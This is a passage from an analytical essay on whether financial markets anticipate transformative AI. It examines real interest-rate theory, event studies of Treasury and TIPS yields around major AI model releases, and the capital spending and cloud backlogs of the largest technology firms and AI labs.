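1 = β × s × E[u′(next year's consumption) / u′(this year's consumption)] × (1 + r)

The term u′ is marginal utility, the value of one more dollar of consumption, which is lower for richer people. E means the average over possible futures. If β is 0.99 and marginal utility is one divided by consumption, the one-year interest rate comes out as follows:

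| What people expect of next year | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 2% growth for certain | 3.0% |
| 10% chance of 30% growth, otherwise 2% growth | 5.3% |
| 10% chance of extinction, otherwise 2% growth | 14.5% |
| Equal chances of 30% growth and a 20% fall | about 0% |

The last row is an exception to the argument. Average expected growth is 5%, which would give an interest rate of 6.1% if that growth were certain. But people save for the possible future in which they are poor, because a dollar is worth most to them there. News that makes the future both richer on average and riskier can therefore lower interest rates.

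The prospect of extinction raises the one-year real interest rate much more than the prospect of explosive growth does, but the two have similar effects on rates over decades. After ten years of 30% growth, people would consume about 14 times as much as today, and an extra dollar would be worth about a fourteenth as much to them. In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish estimated a 30-year real rate of 5.8% if transformative AI were certain to be safe and 6.3% if it were certain to kill everyone, using the same timeline for both.

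The timeline matters more. With no chance of transformative AI, their model gave a 30-year rate of 2.8%. A 50% chance by 2032 added 6.5 percentage points, and a 50% chance by 2027 added 13. The actual rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. They concluded that either investors did not expect transformative AI soon or the bond market was badly wrong. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were still not showing up in interest rates.

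Chow and colleagues use inflation-linked bonds and forecasts from 89 countries, and find that real interest rates are higher when people expect more growth. But nobody has observed 30% growth, and the link may depend on what people can buy. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that there is more than one kind of economic growth. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that if AI keeps creating new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar may stay valuable however rich they become, so growth would give them no reason to save less.

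The level of interest rates is also a poor guide to timeline beliefs because so much else affects it. The 30-year real rate rose by two percentage points in 2022, when the Metaculus forecasts fell most sharply, but Chow and colleagues thought that inflation, the war in Ukraine and the Federal Reserve were much more plausible causes than AI. An event study avoids part of this problem, as long as other news doesn't tend to arrive on the same dates.

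### Thirty release dates

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) measured how bond yields changed around major AI releases. Their July 2026 version uses 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, 16 of them in 2025. The releases are from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, which they chose because these laboratories' models most consistently ranked near the top of Arena, a public leaderboard on which people compare chatbots' answers.

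The analysis uses two windows, one covering 15 trading days on either side of a release and the other covering 30. The windows start before the release because outsiders often see a model early. METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did.

Many of the windows overlap, so a simple average would count some days several times. Andrews and Farboodi instead estimate an effect for each day relative to a release, and let the effects add up when windows overlap:

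change in yield on day t = Σ (effect of being j days from a release) + noise

The sum runs over every release whose window includes day t. For example, 6 August 2025 was one day after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 and one day before OpenAI released GPT-5. With the short window, the regression models that day's change in yields as the "one day after" effect plus the "one day before" effect. Adding the estimated effects across the window gives the total change around a typical release.

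To test whether chance could explain the result, they run the same regression on placebo dates, which are random trading days matched to the number of releases in each calendar year. They repeat this 5,000 times. If random dates rarely produce a change as large as the real ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. The p-value is the share of runs that produce a change that large, and values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant.

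This test assumes that release dates are random within a year, which may not hold because one laboratory's release can prompt another to release sooner. Andrews and Farboodi therefore also run a time-shift test, which keeps the actual release dates and shifts the yield series backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. This test allows releases to cluster, but it has less statistical power, partly because they had to drop releases after 7 July 2025 to leave enough later data.

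Yields fell around the releases. In a simple average over the longer window, the fall exceeded 0.1 percentage points at some maturities (the times until bonds pay out) and lasted about six weeks. In the regression, yields started to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Early access might explain some of the early decline, but much of the movement came before most investors could have tried the model.

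Corporate bond yields fell as well. The result does not depend on any single event, such as the release of GPT-4 and Claude on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. At longer maturities, it also holds after controlling for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. The fall around releases that shortened forecasts remained significant at long maturities even with placebo dates drawn only from days with other scheduled news, such as Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports and technology conferences.

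An earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study covered only releases in 2023 and 2024, so the later releases are a partial new test of its result. In 2025 alone, yields again fell around releases that shortened forecasts, although the estimate is less precise. The original result is therefore less likely to have been a fluke of a small sample.

The overlapping windows remain a problem, however. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, but the whole period had only about 820 trading days. The average day therefore falls in more than two windows, and by 2025 few days outside any window were left for comparison. The regression can separate the effects of overlapping releases only if those effects simply add together and every release has the same pattern.

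### Releases that shortened forecasts

A fall in yields around releases shows only that investors may have reacted to AI news. To connect the fall with timeline beliefs, Andrews and Farboodi split the releases into 17 around which Metaculus's median date for the first general AI system moved earlier and 13 around which it moved later. They measured the change from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after, using the harder of the two questions in the previous section.

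The table gives p-values for a change in yields, corrected for testing many maturities of Treasuries and TIPS. Without the correction, some changes would look significant by chance.

| Releases | Placebo dates, 15 days | Placebo dates, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with an earlier AGI date | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
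| 13 with a later AGI date | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Yields fell significantly around releases that shortened AI timeline forecasts, but there is no sign that they moved around the others. A change in product revenue alone would not obviously produce this difference, so it is the study's best evidence that investors respond to the pace of AI progress.

Still, a small p-value in one group and a large one in another do not prove that the groups differ. With only 13 releases, a moderate fall could go undetected. The paper's rank correlations test the connection more directly. They measure how closely the order of the releases by how far the AGI date moved matches their order by how far yields moved. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders match exactly, and 0 that they are unrelated.

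In the short window, the larger the move to an earlier date, the more yields tended to fall. The correlation is 0.50 for ten-year Treasuries and 0.61 for ten-year TIPS, with a corrected p-value of 0.003. In the long window, the correlations are 0.15 and 0.22, with a corrected p-value of 0.441.

That drop is only weak evidence against the connection, because doubling the window brings in more unrelated news. If this doubled the variance of both series and changed nothing else, a true correlation of 0.50 would fall to about 0.25. With 30 releases, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.19, so 0.15 is compatible with both 0.25 and zero. The long-window result therefore neither confirms nor refutes the connection.

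The short-window result may be too strong. Some releases came so close together that their windows are almost the same: 30 and 31 January 2025, 5 and 7 August, and 12, 17 and 18 November. Releases in each cluster will therefore have nearly identical forecast changes and yield changes. The rank test counts them as separate observations, although each cluster contains little more information than a single observation.

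If investors lower yields when AI progress looks faster, they should raise them when it looks slower, but yields did not rise around the 13 releases that moved the AGI date later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were not really bad news. They cite another Metaculus question, on whether human-level AI will exist before 2040. The probability on this question still rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 releases, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. Most of the movement came in 2022 and 2023, because by late 2023 the probability was consistently above 95% and had little room to rise.

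The drift that moves a median later as time passes could also help explain the puzzle. A release counts as slower if the AGI date moved later by any amount, so the group may include releases from which forecasters learned nothing new. Investors would have no reason to react to those releases in either direction.

Andrews and Farboodi found no systematic response in the S&P 500 index of large US companies or in the shares of Nvidia, which makes the chips that several AI laboratories use. Both mostly followed the path for placebo dates, whichever way the AGI date moved. Investors could still have been reacting to better products. Those should help Nvidia, but its share price is volatile enough to obscure the effect. If the price typically moves 3% a day, random movement over 61 days has a standard deviation of about 23%, or about 6% when averaged over 17 separate releases. The test would then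 miss an effect of less than about 11% more than half the time.

### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample are closed, meaning the company doesn't release the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and run it on their own computers. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) repeated the study with both types, using 47 releases between November 2022 and August 2025. Of these, 24 were closed and 23 were open, including models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek.

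He also found that yields fell around closed releases. By the middle of the third week after a closed release, the 30-year Treasury yield was roughly 0.15 percentage points below its trend. It rose by a similar amount around open releases. At the end of the short window, the estimates are a fall of 0.18 points for closed models and a rise of 0.13 points for open ones, a difference of about 0.30 points (p = 0.01 or less). Across all 47 releases, the effect is close to zero.

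The rise around open models is the less certain half of this result. Its p-value at the end of the window is 0.06, and in some of Björkegren's checks he could not distinguish it from the ordinary trend. The difference between the two types is more robust. He also split the releases by the models' scores on the Arena leaderboard, their distance from the best model at the time, the direction of the Metaculus forecast and, for open models, whether the developer was Chinese. None of these explained the yields as well as openness did. Testing five splits raises the chance of finding a pattern by luck, but a p-value below 0.01 would still be below 0.05 after multiplying by five to correct for this.

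The forecast split matters most here because Andrews and Farboodi rely on it. Björkegren used the same Metaculus question and 15-day window, and found no meaningful difference in yields between releases that moved the forecast AGI date earlier and those that moved it later.

The two results may conflict less than they seem to. If open releases push yields up and closed ones push them down, combining them could hide a link between yields and AGI forecasts. When Björkegren looked only at closed models, yields fell more around releases that brought the forecast AGI date closer, which matches the direction of Andrews and Farboodi's estimate. But he describes his estimates as extremely imprecise, and they don't fully account for overlapping windows, so they neither confirm nor contradict the earlier result.

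Andrews and Farboodi also include five release dates from September to December 2025, after Björkegren's sample ends, and the two studies sometimes date the same model differently. Andrews and Farboodi date xAI's Grok 1.5 to 15 May 2024, while Björkegren dates it to 28 March. They date Google's Gemini 2.0 to 30 January 2025, while he dates it to 11 December 2024. These gaps are longer than the 15 days on either side of a release, so for these two models the studies measure yields in mostly different weeks. A company may announce a model, offer it to some customers and open it to everyone on three separate dates, and it's not obvious when investors learn the most.

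The statistical methods are similar. Björkegren adapted the original study design and used a regression to estimate overlapping effects, and Andrews and Farboodi then adopted that regression for their revision. His main results use conventional standard errors that allow for correlation between nearby days. In his checks with placebo dates, the 95% confidence intervals contained the correct value only 91% to 92% of the time, so his p-values are slightly too small. The findings therefore probably differ more because of the choice of releases than because of the statistics.

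Andrews and Farboodi also checked their results with 14 additional release dates from Meta and DeepSeek. Yields still fell around releases that shortened forecasts and changed little around the others, but the results were less significant. One would expect roughly this if Björkegren is right about open models, because the effects of the new releases would partly cancel out those of the closed ones. One would also expect it if the new releases contained less information about the frontier of AI.

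Björkegren found that forecasts of the AGI date changed in similar ways around open and closed releases, which is the strongest evidence against the timeline explanation. If investors were reacting only to the expected date of AGI, yields should also have changed in similar ways around both kinds of release. They didn't, so something else about the releases probably mattered, such as who would profit from the model or how widely businesses could use it.

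### Why yields might fall

Under the simple theory, faster AI progress should raise interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi found the opposite, and there are several competing explanations.

**Lower growth or a lower risk of extreme outcomes.** The most direct explanation is that the simple theory is correct and investors' beliefs changed. After a release, they may have expected consumption to grow more slowly, or thought extinction or unlimited abundance less likely. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, started from the same theory. In their 2026 version, the average release corresponds to a fall of 0.049 percentage points in expected annual consumption growth, or 0.098 points in the annual probability of an extreme outcome.

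Over 30 releases, those figures add up to 1.47 and 2.93 percentage points, which is implausibly large. In the simple model, an annual extinction risk of 2.93% adds about 2.93 points to the real interest rate. But the 30-year real rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022, before nearly all of these releases. For the risk to have fallen that far, either something else was holding rates down strongly or news between releases kept pushing the risk back up. The direction is also odd, because people would have to react to releases that bring AGI closer by worrying less that AI will kill them or by expecting it to make them poorer.

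Comparing Treasuries with TIPS partly tests the extinction explanation. Extinction would make both worthless to investors, so a change in its probability should affect their prices in the same proportion. Instead, the price of long-term Treasuries rose relative to TIPS, so changes in the probability of extinction or unlimited abundance can't be the whole explanation. Investors may also have lowered their long-run inflation forecasts. Greater uncertainty about growth would lower rates too, but the paper found little sign of it in the pattern across maturities.

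**Wealth shifting to owners of risky assets.** Growth may rise while the people who buy safe bonds become poorer. Caleb Maresca models this in a paper whose abstract is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Under his baseline assumptions, growth rises from 2% to 11%, the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero, and the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%.

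The Euler equation shows how this can happen. Suppose total consumption grows by 11%, but the households that buy bonds own few shares and expect AI to reduce their wages, so their consumption falls by 1%. With β at 0.99, they are willing to lend at 0.99 ÷ 0.99 − 1 = 0%. The growth in total consumption does not affect this rate, because the bond buyers don't share in it.

In their forum post, Chow and colleagues warned against giving inequality too much weight. Asset prices roughly reflect investors' views in proportion to their wealth, so people who expect to become very rich should have a large influence on interest rates, and they have little reason to save. The effect on interest rates depends on who sets the price of safe bonds. Maresca's own models give results in both directions. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that households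 with more wealth when AI arrives will control more of the automated labour. Under that assumption, expecting AI raises interest rates substantially before it arrives.

**A savings glut.** Rich households tend to save a larger share of their income. If AI makes them richer, they will have more money to invest, which can push up the price of safe assets and lower yields. Andrews and Farboodi attribute this kind of model to the economist Ricardo Caballero. Unlike Maresca's explanation, it allows everyone's consumption to rise. Cheaper borrowing could then help fund more AI investment, so AI wealth would also increase spending without any change in timeline beliefs.

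In both of these explanations, AI news makes shareholders richer, but the S&P 500 and Nvidia's share price showed no systematic rise. This is only weak evidence against the explanations, because the share-price tests could easily miss a moderate gain and because some of the gains would go to owners of private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose shares are in neither series.

**Safer public finances.** Investors who become more optimistic about growth might also see Treasuries as safer and accept a lower yield, because faster growth would bring in more tax and make it easier for the US government to repay its debts. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron propose this in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*.

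If this explanation is right, insurance against a US government default should have become cheaper around the releases. Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of five-year contracts mostly followed the placebo path. The gap between corporate and government yields should also have widened, since the government would have become safer relative to companies. Instead, it narrowed slightly, though not significantly, around releases that shortened forecasts. This explanation has been tested the most directly of the four, and the evidence is mostly against it. But AI news could also have made many companies safer, which would hide the effect on the corporate gap.

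None of the four explains why yields fell after releases that shortened forecasts but didn't rise after the others. They also give little reason to expect higher yields after open releases. Open models may raise yields because more businesses borrow money and build their own AI systems instead of renting them from a large technology company. Björkegren suggests this but doesn't test it.

### Better products and shorter forecasts

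The forecast split does not achieve its purpose of separating timeline beliefs from other effects of a release, because a model that surprises forecasters is usually also a better product. An investor could react to the product without having any opinion about AGI.

None of the rival explanations for falling yields requires investors to expect AGI. Good coding assistants and customer-service systems could be enough to make bond buyers expect lower wages and rich shareholders expect larger gains. Better public finances require faster growth, but not necessarily transformative growth. Even if one of these explanations is correct, it would not show whether investors had changed their minds about the date of AGI or about next year's software.

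Comparing yields at different maturities might help separate these effects. In the simplest model, where the path of consumption is given, a two-year interest rate depends only on the next two years. Moving the expected date of AGI from 2033 to 2032 should hardly affect that rate, but should affect the interest rates that investors expect in the 2030s. Andrews and Farboodi found that those more distant rates fell on average around all 30 releases. But around the releases that shortened forecasts, TIPS yields fell most at short maturities. That fits a change in near-term expectations better than a small change in a date several years away. This evidence is not decisive, because short-term rates can also fall if people save more today in response to distant prospects.

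A model's popularity could also be a confounder. If it led forecasters to choose an earlier AGI date and investors to revise their expectations of wages and profits, the rank correlation would be high even if no bond investor had thought about AGI.

A better comparison would use releases with similar commercial prospects but different effects on forecasts. Another would compare a surprising research result that has no product attached with a popular product, released the same year by a different laboratory, that barely changes forecasts. If yields moved only after the research result, timeline beliefs would be a much more likely cause. Thirty releases are too few to divide this way, and flagship models that change forecasts usually have strong commercial prospects too.

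## Capital spending by the largest technology firms

A handful of executives decide how many data centres to build, whereas bond yields combine the expectations of thousands of investors. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together plan about five times as much capital spending in 2026 as in 2022. Their managers evidently expect AI to be profitable, but the spending totals don't show whether they are counting on products they can already sell or on much more capable systems they think are coming.

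### Five firms' spending since 2022

Wachter and Wachter took the five firms' capital expenditure from their annual reports, and used company guidance and analysts' estimates for 2026. They estimated 2027 spending from signed leases, supply agreements and revenue targets because no firm had given a figure for that year.

| Year | Capital expenditure ($ billions) | Change on previous year | Share of US GDP |
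|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | – | 0.6% |
| 2023 | 150 | −3% | – |
| 2024 | 226 | +51% | 0.8% |
| 2025 | 381 | +69% | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | +98% | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | +44% | 3.4% |

For comparison, US telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s. The totals include some spending unrelated to AI but leave out xAI and specialised data-centre companies such as CoreWeave. In their slides, Wachter and Wachter estimate that adding those companies would bring the 2026 figure to $843 billion.

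*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at $640 billion or more in January. By the end of October, their guidance had risen to $720–740 billion, a range also given in EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Microsoft had just cut its figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, so a year's spending also depends on how fast suppliers can build.

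Oracle spent $55.7 billion in the year to May 2026, $5.7 billion more than it had told investors to expect (Stan, 2026, *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more*). It spent another $28.5 billion in the next three months and forecast $70 billion for the year to May 2027 (Asianet Newsable, *ORCL Stock Soars 7% After-Hours*). If Oracle spreads the remaining $41.5 billion evenly over the other nine months, it will have spent about $77 billion between December 2025 and November 2026. That would bring the five-firm total to roughly $800 billion.

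This total is probably a little too high to compare with the earlier ones. ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה* reports that Microsoft spent $45.2 billion between July and September 2026, about 30% more than a year before, which implies about $35 billion for the same months of 2025. Wachter and Wachter use $19.4 billion for those months of 2025, so Microsoft's guidance seems to be based on a broader definition, perhaps one that counts more of its leased equipment.

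### What would justify the spending

Wachter and Wachter ask how productive AI would have to be to justify this spending. They assume that firms invest until the last dollar earns just the return their investors require, and that a sudden jump in productivity, which they call a boom, multiplied the amount of capital worth owning.

They start from the $155 billion of 2022. AI equipment loses about a quarter of its value each year, so if the firms were only replacing what wore out, they owned 155 ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion of AI capital. Write B for the size of the boom. If productivity rises B-fold, so does the desired stock of capital. In the first year firms replace worn-out equipment and build the stock up to its new level, and for three more years they replace a quarter of the larger stock:

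investment in 2024–27 = 620 × [0.25 + (B − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × B]

The actual and forecast figures for those four years add up to $2,452 billion. Solving for B gives

B = (2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 ≈ 2.7

The spending would pay off if AI made this sector's capital and labour about 2.7 times as productive. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026), Jessica Wachter explains that the firms' earnings would have to grow by roughly the same factor, and that this should happen by 2030. She thinks such a gain is unusual for many large companies at once, though not for a single listed company.

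The estimate of 2.7 for B is rough. The 2027 estimate makes up nearly 45% of the $2,452 billion, and if spending that year only matched the 2026 forecast, B would fall to 2.4. If only half of the 2022 spending was for AI, and the other half continued unchanged, B would rise to 4.4. If firms do most of their catching up near the end of the period, which fits the data better than a rush in 2024, the slides give a range of 3.4 to 5.0.

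From 2028 the model allows for further booms of the same size. For each of the two following years it tosses a coin, which produces three scenarios for 2030:

| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | GDP added by AI | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% |

"Transformative" here means one further boom, not transformative AI as defined at the start. Jessica Wachter describes the 50% as the best way to model the fact that nobody knows, and it doesn't come from the spending data. The paper supports it partly with a Metaculus median of about 2028 for AGI. That is close to the forecast for weakly general AI and about four years earlier than the forecast for the first general AI system. Because timeline forecasts helped to justify the scenarios, the scenarios aren't separate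 evidence about timelines.

The method also assumes that managers' expectations are correct, or at least that managers don't waste money on average. When a listener asked about this on the call, Wachter agreed that it was an a priori assumption, but defended it by citing how well the largest companies have allocated capital over the past 20 years. The host disagreed, arguing that these firms had grown mostly by buying competitors, and cited Meta's metaverse spending as a failure. Investors have doubts too. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft lost about $900 billion of market value in one day after their October results, although weak growth in Google's search business was part of the reason.

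If managers are too optimistic, 2.7 is the gain they expect, and the true gain is smaller. The expected gain would be enough for studying motive, since managers can decide to build a data centre because of a mistaken belief. But the method would still have to show what that belief is about.

### A boom that has happened and a boom to come

Wachter and Wachter's own formula shows why it can't. With capital earning one third of the sector's income, as they assume, a firm's desired capital is proportional to

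z × [(1 − p) + p × B^(2/3)]^(3/2)

where z is current productivity, p is the probability of a boom next year, and B is again its size. The bracket measures the value of being ready for a boom. If p is zero, the bracket equals 1 and only current productivity matters.

If a 2.7-fold boom has already happened and nobody expects another, z and desired capital are both 2.7 times as high as before. Now suppose that the boom has not happened yet, but everyone is certain that it will come next year. With p = 1, the bracket becomes B^(2/3), and raising that to the power of 3/2 gives B, so desired capital is again 2.7 times as high. A firm has to order its equipment before the boom arrives, so it builds the same amount in either case.

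With a 50% chance of a boom, B^(2/3) is about 1.93, the bracket is 1.47, and desired capital rises 1.78 times without any change in what AI can do today. In Wachter and Wachter's figures, it goes from $1,669 billion to $2,966 billion. Each row of the following table therefore explains the same investment:

| Productivity gain so far | Chance of a further 2.7-fold boom next year | Rise in desired capital |
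|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | 0% | 2.7-fold |
| 1.5-fold | 50% | 2.7-fold |
| 1.2-fold | 75% | 2.7-fold |
| none | 100% | 2.7-fold |

The paper assumes that the top row applies. It sets the probability of another boom before 2028 at about zero, so it treats all of the firms' spending before then as a response to a boom that has already occurred. Wachter and Wachter concede in the slides that this conflates the size of a boom with its probability, because some of the contracts signed for 2027 must reflect hopes of later booms.

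A small chance of a much larger gain would have the same effect. The paper translates Dario Amodei's prediction of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" into 300 million additional workers who each produce $175,000 a year, which would multiply the AI sector's output by about 22. With B = 22 in the formula, a 14% chance of such a jump next year would raise desired capital 2.7-fold even if AI had not yet made anyone more productive. An executive who thought Amodei was very probably wrong could therefore build as much as one who expected no such jump but had seen productivity nearly triple.

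Output could help to distinguish a boom that has happened from one that firms only expect. In Wachter and Wachter's model, a boom that has happened eventually raises the sector's output by a factor of 2.7. If firms have only built up capital in anticipation, output rises by a factor of 1.4, because capital earns a third of income. Wachter and Wachter write that the boom appears in investment data but not yet in productivity data, which under their model is evidence that firms are investing in anticipation. However, productivity statistics can miss a new technology for years, and sales have grown quickly. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and the revenue of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rose 48%, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

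Even a perfect split between the two terms would not separate commercial success from timeline beliefs, because managers may expect a boom from something other than AGI. The lifetime of the equipment slightly narrows down when they expect it. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years. Expecting AGI in 2040 would not justify buying those servers in 2026. Most of the spending makes sense only if the boom arrives by the early 2030s, whether or not it comes from AGI.

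### What executives say about AGI

The five firms' leaders have described AGI very differently. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was now in sight. Two months later he said in an interview that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being too slow was the greater risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, interviewed in February 2025, dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI as benchmark hacking and said the real test was whether the world economy grew by 10%.

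Sundar Pichai of Alphabet guessed in mid-2025 that AGI would come slightly after 2030, and didn't think the definition mattered much. His best-known reason for spending doesn't depend on that date. In July 2024 he told analysts that the risk of under-investing was dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing, partly because Google could find other uses for spare capacity. In September 2024 Larry Ellison of Oracle told analysts that a few companies, and perhaps one country, would fight for technical supremacy in AI for the next five to ten years. His prediction is about what Oracle's customers will want, and could come true even if none of them ever builds AGI.

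Andy Jassy of Amazon describes AI as a very large market. On the October 2026 earnings call, Amazon called it a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and forecast that its cloud business would grow more than 40% in each of 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald counted mentions of superintelligence on these calls and found none at Amazon or Google.

On recent calls, most of the firms attributed their spending to demand. Pichai credited Google Cloud's growth to demand for AI infrastructure, and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that "we still have demand that exceeds supply". Oracle (2026) also reported that demand was growing faster than supply. Ellison didn't speak on the company's June call, according to *Oracle Q4 Earnings* (Millward, 2026), and co-chief executive Mike Sicilia told analysts that customers had moved past experimenting with AI. Even Meta, which has a division named Superintelligence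 Labs, talked about making its Muse model ten times cheaper to run so that it could turn a profit.

These statements are weak evidence of motive because speakers adapt them to their audience. Shareholders want to hear about orders, so an executive who privately expects AGI in 2029 would still talk about orders on an earnings call. Researchers whom Meta is trying to hire may be more interested in hearing about superintelligence.

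### Belief and spending across the five firms

If belief in AGI drives spending, Meta should have increased its spending more than Amazon or Microsoft. The table compares spending in 2024 with Wachter and Wachter's forecasts for 2026.

| Firm | 2024 ($ billions) | 2026 forecast ($ billions) | Multiple | Multiple with years aligned | Increase ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83 | 200 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 117 |
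| Alphabet | 53 | 180 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 127 |
| Meta | 39 | 135 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 96 |
| Microsoft | 44 | 175 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 131 |
| Oracle | 7 | 65 | 9.3 | 4.6 | 58 |

Microsoft's simple multiple is higher than Meta's, although Nadella is the most dismissive of the five about AGI. But the simple multiples include an extra six months of growth for Microsoft and Oracle, because their 2024 figures cover financial years that ended in mid-2024, while their 2026 figures cover roughly the calendar year. Averaging their 2024 and 2025 financial years approximates calendar 2024 and lowers Microsoft's multiple to 3.2 and Oracle's to 4.6.

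Microsoft then drops below Alphabet and Meta, and the order seems to fit the belief explanation much better. Amazon and Microsoft, the two firms whose leaders say least in favour of AGI, have the lowest multiples. This result isn't robust. Wachter and Wachter give a range of $155–195 billion for Microsoft in 2026, which puts its aligned multiple between 2.8 and 3.6. In dollars, Microsoft's increase is the largest and Meta's is the second smallest. Oracle has the highest multiple mainly because it spent so little in 2024.

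With only five firms, a correlation between belief and spending would have to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Someone would also have to rank the firms' leaders by belief before looking at the spending, and it's not obvious whether Ellison should rank above or below Pichai.

Including more firms would not solve the problem if they competed as closely as these do. Suppose that one firm spends an extra $100 billion because its chief executive expects AGI, and a rival whose chief executive does not expect it spends an extra $80 billion to avoid losing customers. The belief has caused $180 billion of spending, but a comparison of the two firms would attribute only the $20 billion difference to it. If rivals matched each other's increases in full, belief could cause all of the spending without explaining any of the variation between firms.

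Competition can also raise spending above what any shared belief would support. Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 model by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz in which firms race for a prize that only one can win. Each invests as though it had a good chance of winning, so together they invest too much. The five firms are building for overlapping markets, and they can't all win the share they are building for. Shareholders add to the pressure. The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) reports that they worry about both overspending and falling behind rivals. A chief executive with no opinion about AGI could reasonably conclude that spending too little would put their job at greater risk than spending too much.

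### Who is behind the orders

Signed contracts seem to offer a way to separate commercial demand from AI timeline beliefs, because a firm can build to fill orders whatever it believes about AGI. Cloud companies report a backlog, which is contracted revenue for services they haven't yet delivered. Oracle's was $664 billion in September 2026. Microsoft's was $627 billion in March, and Google Cloud's was about $460 billion. These backlogs are large enough to justify a lot of construction.

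A few AI companies placed many of the orders in the cloud providers' backlogs. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), which draws on the company's IPO prospectus. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy a further $250 billion of services from Microsoft, and the Wall Street Journal had reported a month earlier that OpenAI would buy about $300 billion from Oracle. If those agreements still stand and Microsoft and Oracle have delivered little of the capacity so far, OpenAI accounts for around 40% of Microsoft's backlog and 45% of Oracle's.

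The next question is what motivates the customers. Anthropic's total purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, came to $900.9 billion in November 2026, with $70.7 billion due within a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's own customers have made no comparable commitment and can leave at any time.

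Anthropic also uses most of its computing power for training, research and internal work rather than for serving those customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that these uses took at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, while serving customers took at most 27%. If Anthropic used the $276 billion it owes the three cloud companies in the same proportions, at least $183 billion would go to these uses and at most about $73 billion to serving customers. The cloud companies can count the whole sum as contracted demand, although much of it pays for systems that don't exist yet.

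It is harder to judge how far those systems are a bet on AGI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the prospectus as saying that the core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. On that reading, the orders depend on something very close to a belief in short timelines. But a prospectus is written partly to attract investors, and a company that cared only about next year's revenue would also spend heavily on research, because customers switch to better models.

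The orders could make sense even without another leap in capability. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier, and $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, or about $67 billion a year at that pace. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. Revenue would have to grow by a little over 50% to match that, and it grew 45% in the third quarter. An executive with no view on AGI could have approved the deals based on those figures. Such deals would have looked riskier in early 2025, when Anthropic earned 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing, compared with $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic attributes the improvement to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, before it had the revenue to justify the purchase.

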